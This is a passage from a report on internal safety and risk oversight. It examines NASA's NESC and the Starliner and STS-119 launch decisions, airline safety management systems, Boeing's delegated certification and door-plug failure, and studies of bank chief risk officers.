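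It is less clear whether the NESC has stop authority. Its first director, Ralph Roe, told reporters in 2004 that it could stop a flight or the use of a piece of hardware. The clearest early example of a delay is the X-43A, an uncrewed experimental aircraft. One team member contacted the NESC with a concern about the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the flight was delayed until engineers had dealt with it. The aircraft flew successfully in March 2004. This account comes from the NESC itself, and nobody has shown that the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

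The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Technical Update* (2023) describes an advisory body that had completed more than 1,200 assessments and could call on about 1,100 experts, nearly three-quarters of them from NASA. Tim Wilson, then its director, recalled that programmes at first feared it would slow them down, and that staff had to "elbow" their way to the table. By 2023 programmes were inviting it in. It had more than 160 requests in progress and a capped budget, so it prioritised problems on vehicles in flight and postponed others. None of the three assessments Wilson considered most important stopped a launch. One found that a standard method overestimated how long cracks in pressure tanks would take to cause failure.

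This suggests that the NESC mostly changes how engineers design and test things. Wilson also said that his staff had to follow a programme's daily work to be useful in an emergency, but also had to stay independent of it. They managed this partly by building their own simulations alongside the programme's.

### The valve on STS-119

In November 2008, controllers watching the launch of the shuttle Endeavour noticed that too much hydrogen was flowing from one engine back to the fuel tank. After Endeavour landed, an X-ray showed that a piece had broken off a poppet, the small moving plug that regulates flow through a valve. The next flight, Discovery's STS-119, used the same type of valve. If another fragment broke off and punctured a hydrogen pipe, NASA could lose the shuttle and its crew. There were only twelve flight-certified valves, and nobody had made them for years.

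*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), a NASA magazine article, follows the argument through three flight readiness reviews, where each group must declare itself "go" or "no-go". At the first, on 3 February 2009, engineers from Johnson Space Center said they could not estimate how likely another break was. Managers postponed the launch and, after further changes, aimed for 27 February.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly fourteen hours. The shuttle programme went into it wanting to fly, and its written recommendation was to "accept the risks as discussed" and use the installed valves (Bergin 2009, *STS-119*). In tests, fragments fired at metal plates at around 425 feet per second had left gouges and tears, although those fragments were larger than the one that had broken off Endeavour's valve. Some participants thought the analysis still showed a low enough risk. Others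 objected that nobody understood why the valve had broken. Some managers wanted to redesign the valves before any launch (Harwood 2009, *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate*).

During the meeting an engineer, Gene Grush, learned by telephone that one of the test sites had used the wrong material, and he stood up and told the others. The test fragments had been softer than the real ones, so the reassuring results no longer showed a margin of safety.

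Bill Gerstenmaier, NASA's head of space operations, chaired the review. Near the end he described how a delay would affect the space station and later shuttle flights, which a few participants took as pressure to approve the launch. He then gave each group forty minutes to confer. In Thiokol's private discussion in 1986, managers had made the decision in place of their engineers. This time the engineering and safety organisations themselves opposed the launch, as did some directors of NASA centres, and Gerstenmaier did not approve it.

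NASA resolved the matter with a better inspection method. Technicians had to polish a poppet before electron microscopes could find small cracks in it, but polishing could upset the valve's balance, and NASA had closed the facility that could have retested the valve. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried an eddy-current probe, which sends small electric currents through metal and detects how cracks disturb them. Engineers had earlier dismissed the technique because the probe was too big for the valve, but Bryson and a team from Johnson made it work without polishing. Other engineers found that small cracks grew slowly. NASA could therefore choose valves with no detectable cracks and expect any cracks it had missed not to cause a failure within one flight. *STS-126 MPS#2 GH2 Flow Control Valve Broken Poppet* describes the NESC's study of how reliably inspectors could find cracks this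 way.

The third review, on 6 March, approved a launch on 11 March. An unrelated leak postponed it by four days, and Discovery then flew safely. The refusal on 20 February had delayed the launch by twelve days, which used up most of the time before a Russian Soyuz flight to the station on 26 March. A longer delay would have forced NASA to reconsider the launches that followed.

This strictly counts as a changed decision, because the programme had put its recommendation to fly in writing before the objectors prevailed. NASA had an interest in publishing a success story in its magazine, but Bergin reported the recommendation within days of the meeting, from the presentations themselves. Nobody can know whether Discovery would have been lost if it had launched on 27 February. The people who wanted a redesign did not get one before the flight.

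### Bringing Starliner home empty

After the shuttles retired, NASA paid two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other had to stop flying. SpaceX built Crew Dragon. Boeing, which set up a corporate safety organisation after its 737 MAX crashes, built Starliner under a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract. NASA was buying a service, so it saw less of Starliner's design than it had of the shuttle's.

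Starliner's small steering thrusters failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter from NASA's administrator to its staff, concedes that the inquiries into those flights often fixed the immediate cause or accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then agreed to fly a crew without establishing whether the thrusters would overheat. Vaughan had described the same habit in the NASA of the 1980s, and the agency's post-Columbia safety bodies did not prevent it from leading to a crewed launch.

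Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a stay of about eight days on the space station. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control its movement. The crew and ground controllers restored four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should go home in it.

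Boeing thought the astronauts should return on Starliner. Leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, also gave colleagues the impression throughout the summer that they were ready to undock. The space station programme, the flight operations directorate and the technical authorities had doubts. Ground tests in New Mexico reproduced the thruster fault, in which a Teflon seal heated up, swelled and restricted the flow of oxidiser. But engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters would survive on the way home. SpaceNews reported that Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, considered this uncertainty one of the most important factors in the decision to return Starliner without its crew, and that he had realised only in the final week that it could not bring them back.

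On 24 August every NASA organisation at the review voted to send the capsule back empty, including the NESC, all three technical authorities and the Commercial Crew Program itself (SpacePolicyOnline, *Starliner Will Return Empty*, 2024). Boeing remained willing to fly the astronauts. They stayed in orbit until March 2025, about nine months in total, and two other astronauts lost their places on the next Crew Dragon to make room for them. Boeing, which had already lost $1.6 billion on Starliner, did not get to show it could complete a crewed flight.

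The objectors in 2024 had an advantage over Columbia's engineers because the crew could wait safely on the station for another spacecraft, which made it much easier to be cautious. Even so, some people told investigators that managers whose early experience was on the shuttle seemed to assume that accepting the risk was the only realistic way to bring the crew home.

Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September. *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reported that officials said at the time that the crew would have survived. But a thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent, leaving one backup for that direction of control. NASA's investigators later wrote that a crew would have died if the backup had failed too. The safe landing is therefore only weak evidence that NASA was too cautious.

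### What the investigators heard about dissent

In August 2024 NASA presented its Starliner decision as proof that it had learned to listen. Its safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence". When asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials said there was not yet a decision to dissent from. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, later said the meetings had been tense but denied that they were "yelling screaming" meetings.

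An independent team appointed by NASA in February 2025 interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about the organisational side of the Starliner flight. NASA published the team's 312-page report in February 2026. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, quotes one person who told the team "There was yelling in meetings" and reports that another called the meetings probably the ugliest environment they had worked in. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the managers made their decision at one.

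*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage in which the investigators report that the technical authorities and other NASA groups outside the programme felt its leaders undervalued or ignored their input. These groups needed what the investigators call "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. Some people stopped objecting because they thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee summed up the mood as "Why bother?" Some also felt that they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Thiokol's and Columbia's engineers had made the same complaint.

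These are recollections, and people who were on opposite sides of a bitter argument may remember it unfairly, but several interviewees brought up the conduct in meetings without being asked. Their accounts also make the unanimous vote in August harder to interpret. SpacePolicyOnline quoted Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, as a little surprised that nobody had disagreed. The evidence may have persuaded everyone by then, but the vote does not show how hard the doubters had to work in June and July. The formal dissent procedure was of little use in those weeks because it applied to decisions, and the programme's leaders were shaping the outcome before any decision was made.

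The investigators also found that NASA and Boeing had overlapping roles, which made it unclear who had the authority to decide, according to SpaceQ (2026). NASA could have cleared up some of this confusion by declaring a mishap soon after the docking, which would have brought in established rules for who investigates and who decides. The damage exceeded the financial threshold for the most serious category a hundredfold. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the choice not to declare a mishap, and that the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. A new administrator risks little by criticising decisions made under a predecessor, but members of NASA's outside safety panel had publicly raised the missing declaration two months earlier. NASA classified the flight as a mishap on 19 February 2026, more than twenty months after the thrusters failed.

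## Aviation: airline safety programmes and Boeing

At NASA, engineers with safety concerns had to win an argument in a meeting, usually shortly before a launch. American airlines have tried to make safety warnings more routine, so that a pilot can report a small mistake and someone has to look into it. Boeing, which has the same regulator, adopted a similar system much later, and it had barely reached the factory floor when a panel blew out of a new Boeing aircraft in January 2024.

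### How an airline's system works

A safety management system is a set of procedures a company uses to look for hazards in its own operations, judge how serious they are, make changes, and check whether the changes worked. The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists four parts in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018): a safety policy, risk management, safety assurance (continual checks on whether the measures work) and safety promotion (training and communication). The FAA required all scheduled airlines to have such a system by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline. Each airline must name an executive accountable for safety, and must analyse the risks before adding a new aircraft type or route. Uber later borrowed the model for its self-driving cars.

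The system depends on information that managers would not otherwise get, and much of it comes from flight-data monitoring. Airliners record hundreds of measurements on every flight, and the airline uses software to find flights that exceeded set limits, such as by approaching too fast or too steeply. If forty crews in one month approach the same runway too fast, the likely cause is the procedure or air traffic control's instructions rather than carelessness by the pilots. Airlines normally hide the pilots' names from the analysts. If the analysts need an explanation, a go-between, often from the pilots' union, contacts the crew.

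The recordings show what an aircraft did but often not why, so airlines also need crews to describe their own mistakes. Since the late 1990s the FAA has run protected reporting programmes. It responds to an honest mistake with training or a better procedure, but still takes legal action over reckless or intentional violations. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower, and reported themselves. They explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew that feared losing its licences might have said less, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

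The FAA also describes how an airline responded to a tail strike, in which an aircraft's tail hit the runway during take-off and the crew stopped. The airline concluded that unevenly seated passengers had probably upset the aircraft's balance. Its staff mapped every step of loading passengers and calculating weight to find where errors could occur. They then added a checklist to the flight attendants' manual, which requires attendants to count the passengers and check that they are spread evenly before telling the pilots that the cabin is ready. This remedy was cheap and didn't require cancelling flights. The airline shared data from the new process with the FAA, whose inspectors scheduled extra assessments of it. The FAA doesn't name the airline or give figures for later tail strikes, so the case illustrates the procedure but is weaker evidence of its effect.

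Airlines can detect some hazards only by pooling their data. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, but reports from many airlines showed that the alarms also went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to discount them. Analysts identified what triggered the false alarms, the industry adopted two changes, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms.

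### What explains the fall in fatal accidents

American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. In 1997 the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

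The team started with accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Specialists reconstructed the chain of events in ten well-documented crashes, listed 106 possible remedies and scored each for how well it would work. A second group asked which remedies the industry could afford and carry out in time. It turned the best into a short list of projects and set out who would do what, by when and at what cost. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent officials senior enough to commit it to act.

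Matthews reports that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen by 73% by autumn 2007, a figure that came largely from the team's own model. Analysts gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how far each project would reduce the chance of a repeat. In a simplified version, a crash that killed everyone aboard counts as 1, and a warning device that would prevent six in ten such crashes removes 0.6. The people who chose the projects therefore also estimated how well those projects worked. The team put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings at more than $670 million a year, so the projects would have been worthwhile even if the estimates were several times too optimistic.

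The FAA later reported an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits this to the team's measures, but the FAA is more cautious and also cites new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The FAA did not require airlines to have safety management systems until 2015, so that requirement cannot have caused the fall. Protected reporting and the team's projects began at about the right time and could have contributed, but they spread gradually while airlines were also buying better aircraft.

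Private and other small aircraft had a parallel safety effort, but their fatal accident rate did not improve significantly, while the airlines' rate fell by 74%, according to Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* One plausible reason is that an airline can order thousands of pilots to follow a new procedure and then check its flight data, whereas a private pilot can ignore safety advice. But private aircraft are also older on average, and their pilots fly less often, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the airlines' programmes.

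Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that a single one can shift the statistics. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. The deaths add up to 13.9 full planeloads, counting an accident that kills half the people aboard as half a planeload. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Records already contained thousands of close encounters between planes and helicopters near Reagan National Airport, but nobody had acted on the pattern in time.

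### Certifying aircraft on the regulator's behalf

The FAA has delegated some of its work since the 1920s. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it allows a company's employees to approve designs, witness tests and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. Boeing's ODA unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the February 2024 report of an expert panel ordered by Congress. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA when doing delegated work and must act independently of the company.

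The last step for a new aircraft is to receive an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A unit member inspects the aircraft, reviews its records, documents the result, issues the certificate and sends the paperwork to the FAA. Boeing cannot deliver the aircraft for airline service without this certificate. A unit member who refuses to sign can therefore hold up a sale worth tens of millions of dollars, which gives these employees far more formal power than the safety engineers at nuclear plants had.

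Unit members depend on Boeing for their pay and careers, which is the arrangement's obvious weakness. The FAA accepts this partly because it lacks the staff to do the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more.

### Warnings inside the 737 MAX programme

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false sensor reading set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff and published in September 2020, describes several internal warnings.

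In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time. In an earlier simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. Neither Boeing nor the delegated employees who knew of this result told the FAA. AirInsight (2020) reported the committee's conclusion that Boeing had either inadequately addressed or dismissed internal concerns about MCAS.

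In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because tired workers were falling behind and making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson's lawyers, Constantine Cannon, say the House report confirmed his concerns. Boeing has denied that his concerns had any connection with the crashes.

The committee also obtained Boeing's November 2016 survey of the employees who did delegated work. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing itself asked the questions, two years before the first crash, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers.

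An employee who resisted such pressure could not always count on the FAA's support. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reported that the committee criticised the agency for deciding in Boeing's favour against its own inspectors' recommendations. The 2024 panel heard of similar cases, in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's oversight team and Boeing's delegated employees without consulting them.

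### Boeing's reforms and the expert panel

In 2009, when the FAA considered requiring manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be "small". In 2015, Boeing promised to adopt such a system as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses.

The board moved faster after the second crash. In 2019 it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of directors, which oversees spacecraft such as Starliner as well as airliners. It also placed all of Boeing's engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Boeing set up a central safety organisation, whose head answered to both the chief engineer and the board committee, and opened a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who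 reports to the chief engineer, and separated the delegated unit from the design engineers and business units.

Most of these changes improved reporting lines. The head of the safety organisation could now reach directors without going through the executives responsible for selling airliners. In its account of the reforms, the panel did not mention any power for the chief aerospace safety officer to stop a delivery. The panel also calculated that product safety had determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

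Panel members interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and studied seven staff surveys. They thought the new structure made it harder to interfere with delegated employees but still allowed retaliation through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. Some engineers in the unit rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Managers who set an employee's pay could also end up investigating that employee's safety report. Many staff doubted that Speak Up reports were anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager, in which case the concern might never enter the safety management system.

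Boeing could report how many employees had completed its safety training, but not whether they had understood it. When the panel asked for measurements showing that the new protections for delegated employees worked, the company supplied none. Boeing had no procedures for deciding which business decisions might affect safety, although it had detailed ones for assessing product decisions.

Boeing said it supported the panel's work, had taken important steps since 2019 and had more to do, according to *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report*. The panel credited some of those steps, including a programme that trained employees to explain the system to colleagues. The panel's evidence shows more about what staff knew and feared than about whether Boeing's aircraft had become safer. Some interviewees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them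 more guarded.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel published its report, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing through about 14,800 feet when a door plug blew out. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines need an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how this happened.

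Boeing workers at Renton opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could repair damaged rivets beside it. Company rules required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection once the plug was closed, but nobody did. The only door worker with much experience of these plugs was on leave. Someone closed the plug the next evening without its bolts, and a cabin wall panel soon hid it. The inspector who signed off the area on 20 September checked that the rivet paperwork was complete but did not look at the aircraft. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called this "a single point of failure" because the whole process depended on somebody remembering to file a record.

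Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers were breaking the removal rules. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases where they applied. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA recorded 16 compliance problems with the instructions. Boeing repeatedly revised the text and sent staff reminders, but neither solved the problem.

In June 2023, Boeing opened a formal risk review of removals under its safety management system. The company had therefore recognised the general hazard three months before anyone touched the plug on the Alaska aircraft, but the review was still unfinished when the plug blew out. Boeing issued revised instructions in June 2024. Babcock and Wilcox had similarly left a safety question unanswered for months before the Three Mile Island accident.

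A working system should also have examined the change in Boeing's workforce. The company cut production after the 737 MAX crashes and again during the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen in a decade from about half to between 25% and 30%. Boeing's head of quality did not know of any risk assessment of this change.

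The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system was immature, lacked formal FAA oversight and had not identified the risk of such an error. The FAA had accepted the system in 2020, and Boeing expected to finish extending it to the production line in 2025. None of the 15 factory staff and front-line managers the NTSB asked could explain what a safety management system was. The sample was small, and most of them said they felt comfortable raising concerns with their managers. The NTSB had planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture but dropped it after a seven-week strike, so it reached no conclusion on whether schedule pressure had contributed.

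After the accident, more than 70,000 Boeing employees attended sessions on quality, and new door workers must now perform each task ten times under supervision. Under a new "move ready" rule, a 737 may not advance to the next position in the factory until workers finish specified tasks, unless managers complete a safety risk assessment and have a plan to control the risk. Unlike Speak Up and the reminders, this rule can hold up production. OPB (2025) reported that Homendy said Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many improvements but that the company needed to do more.

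### The new rule and Boeing's powers in 2026

In April 2024 the FAA extended the requirement for safety management systems to aircraft manufacturers, charter airlines and air tour operators. Boeing has until 28 May 2027 to declare that it complies, according to the FAA (2025). The rule should bring closer inspection. Before the door-plug accident, none of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had audited Boeing's voluntary system or been trained to do so.

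The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Agency officials tried to restore this power in August 2023, but the door-plug accident ended the attempt. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the officials had no objective criteria for restoring it and that inspectors were finding more problems on the 737, according to View from the Wing.

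In September 2025 the FAA began a more careful trial, in which its inspectors and Boeing's delegated employees issued certificates in alternate weeks. The same month, the agency sought a $3.1 million fine from Boeing. ArcaMax reported that the agency alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a member of that unit to sign off a 737 MAX. The proposed fine covered conduct between September 2023 and February 2024, at least two years after Boeing reorganised the unit to protect its independence.

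After the two groups had alternated weeks for eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that their inspections had produced comparable findings. It returned the power to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026) reports that the agency has also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47. The agency has been slower to trust Boeing with new designs. Before approving the smaller 737-7 in August 2026, it carried out or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work itself.

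The trial was a fairer test than most in this field, because both groups inspected the same models from the same factories in the same months. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and may have been stricter than usual. An inspection at the end of production can also miss anything already behind the cabin walls, as the door plug was on the Alaska aircraft. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more of their time earlier in manufacturing, and will monitor Boeing's safety management system and safety culture.

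## Banks and their chief risk officers

The FAA could compare two groups of inspectors at Boeing because it had them take turns at the same work. Researchers can also compare banks. Hundreds of American banks publish detailed accounts, and the daily swings in their share prices give a rough measure of risk, so economists don't have to wait for banks to fail. Banks also created senior risk posts at different times and gave them different amounts of authority. Several groups of researchers have used these differences to test whether an internal risk function makes a bank safer, with different results.

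### What a risk officer does and how a limit works

A large bank lends and trades through many separate units. Each unit knows its own positions, but one event can cause losses in several units at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, begin with a 2008 speech by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. He said that senior managers at some firms had not realised how much their firms could lose on American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). They knew about the mortgages on their firms' own books but overlooked others held through separate companies, trading partners and complex securities.

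The chief risk officer is supposed to track the bank's total risk. The officer's staff add up exposures across the bank, check the models that traders use to value their positions, and propose limits for the board to approve. They also monitor whether the trading desks stay within those limits. A bank's lending and trading units are its first line of defence, and the risk officer's staff are the second.

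Suppose a bank's board decides that its bond desk must never risk losing more than $20 million if interest rates rise by one percentage point. (Bond prices fall when rates rise.) The desk owns $400 million of bonds, and its model predicts that such a rise would cut their value by 4%, or $16 million. A trader then buys another $200 million of the same bonds. The predicted loss is now $24 million, which is $4 million over the limit.

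The risk officer's staff should notice within a day and tell the head of the desk. If they have stop authority, they can make the desk sell $100 million of bonds, which brings the predicted loss back to $20 million. But the bank can also end the breach without selling anything. The chief executive could raise the limit to $25 million, or the desk could adopt a new model in which the bonds lose only 3%, so that the predicted loss falls to $18 million. Either change might be reasonable, since the old limit may have been too low for a growing bank, or the old model too pessimistic. However, neither would reduce the bank's actual loss if interest rates rose.

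### An index of the risk function's strength

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 publicly listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. All were among the 100 largest at the end of 2007, and together they held 78% of the American banking system's assets. The two economists read the companies' annual filings and scored each one, for every year from 1994 to 2009, on six measures:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job, responsible for risk across the company
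- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the person's pay, excluding shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

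The economists used relative pay as a sign of the risk officer's standing. This measure is rough because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, the economists assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. They then combined the six measures into a single index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the measures to capture as much of the variation between companies as possible.

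Banks make money by taking risks, so a good risk function might not make a bank's results any steadier on ordinary days. The economists therefore looked mainly at tail risk, the size of losses in the rare worst outcomes. For each year, they calculated the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days for a bank's shares, about 12 or 13 days. The mean for the whole sample was 4.7%, which they recorded as a tail risk of 0.047.

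Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it. The coefficient on a bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 was −0.029, after adjustment for size, capital, bad loans and several other features. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Citigroup 0.48. Multiplying this gap by the coefficient suggests that on the worst days of 2007 and 2008, a bank with JPMorgan's score would lose about two percentage points less of its share value than an otherwise similar bank with Citigroup's. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in those years.

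The relationship also held from 1995 to 2010, with coefficients between −0.008 and −0.022. The strongest estimate came from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. In that comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the index (0.28 points) was associated with 13% lower tail risk, versus 5% in a simpler comparison across banks.

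A bank's appetite for risk can also change. New directors might strengthen the risk function and sell risky assets in the same year, and the stronger risk function would then seem to have caused a fall in risk that came from the directors' caution. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions around the time of Russia's 1998 debt crisis, since a change in one bank's appetite for risk should not affect its peers' scores. The estimate for 2001 to 2010 was −0.021, close to the earlier results, but it was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Banks of similar size may also have learned the same lessons at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking and that changing preferences matter too, and they say the two are very difficult to separate.

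The results don't show which part of the index matters most. When the economists compared each bank with itself over time and tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight separately, neither had a significant relationship with tail risk.

Banks did not seem to learn much from bad experiences either. Those with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This makes it more likely that the index partly measures a bank's general attitude to risk.

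### Risk officers and derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) covers much the same period but reaches a less favorable conclusion. According to the University of Toronto, its sample was the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. The three sociologists offer two explanations.

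Pernell argues, in a press release from the American Sociological Association, that risk officers stopped presenting their job as keeping risk low and began to promise the highest return for the risk taken. Suppose one trade should earn $10 million and could lose $100 million, while a derivative should earn $9 million and, according to the bank's model, could lose only $50 million. The derivative earns almost twice as much per dollar of measured risk. A risk officer who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns and sees unused room under a risk limit as wasted might recommend buying two derivatives, which should earn $18 million for the same measured risk as the first trade. If the model is wrong and each derivative could lose $150 million, the bank would be taking three times the risk of the first trade, but its reported risk would be the same.

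The second explanation is that trading managers who used to police themselves may relax once a bank has a senior risk officer, because somebody already seems to be dealing with the problem. Psychologists describe a similar effect in individuals, called moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Critics of the three lines of defence had a similar worry about layers of checking.

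Both mechanisms are plausible, but the pattern in derivatives proves neither, because a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with large derivatives businesses had higher index scores, but once they controlled properly for size, a high score before the crisis did not reliably predict more derivatives trading during it.

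Banks use derivatives to reduce risks as well as to take them, so holding them doesn't necessarily put a bank in danger. A risk officer can therefore encourage their use and still reduce the bank's losses on its worst days. The result depends a good deal on whether the officer understands what the model leaves out.

### A law that made banks create the function

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Federal Reserve rules under the act required those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve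 Bank of Cleveland.

The economists collected data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. In their main test, they compared banks that lacked the required function when the law passed with banks that already had it. Both groups had to follow Dodd-Frank's many other rules, so those rules should have affected them about equally. If risk committees and risk officers make banks safer, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to add them. The economists measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, but also used Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk.

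Fourteen banks had to create a risk committee, and 38 already had one. Risk fell sharply in both groups, as one would expect after the crisis. The two groups' changes in volatility differed by 0.001, which was not statistically significant.

Only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer under the law, too few to settle whether doing so made them riskier. Their volatility rose by 0.004 relative to the 19 banks that already had one, equivalent to 23% of the typical bank's volatility. But the crisis had hit those 19 banks harder, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. The relative increase disappeared when the economists left out 2008 and 2009.

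In a second test, the economists compared banks with assets of $3 billion to $17 billion on either side of the $10 billion line and found no significant difference in risk. They could not run a useful version of this test for chief risk officers because only three suitable banks were close enough to the $50 billion line.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same economists, summarises a later version of their study with data to 2018. They ran 120 variations of the analysis, using five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. Chance alone could produce a few significant results among so many tests, and the variations reuse the same banks, so the 14% is weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

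The null result for risk committees is fairly convincing, but it applies only to banks that had chosen not to have a committee before the law required one. Some of those banks may have been simple lenders that had little use for a committee.

### Whether the studies conflict

A bank can have a chief risk officer and still ignore that person's warnings. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert his superiors to the dangers of subprime and similar loans before the crisis but could not restrain them. Freddie Mac would have met a rule that only required it to employ someone in that role.

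Balasubramanyan and colleagues reconcile their findings with the earlier ones by noting that Dodd-Frank determined whether a bank had a risk function, while the index mostly measured how strong it was. Under the index's broad definition, which counted chief credit officers and some others, 40% of banks had a risk officer in 1994 and all did by 2008. From then on, scores differed only because of rank, pay and board oversight. Both findings can be true if strong functions reduced risk and new, possibly weak ones had no effect.

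This may well be right, but the studies also differ in method. The Dodd-Frank study was better able to separate causation from correlation than the index study. Perhaps strong risk functions look effective only because careful banks have them. If so, a better test of strength would also find no effect. To settle this, researchers would need a law that gave some risk officers real authority over risk limits and left others with only a title.

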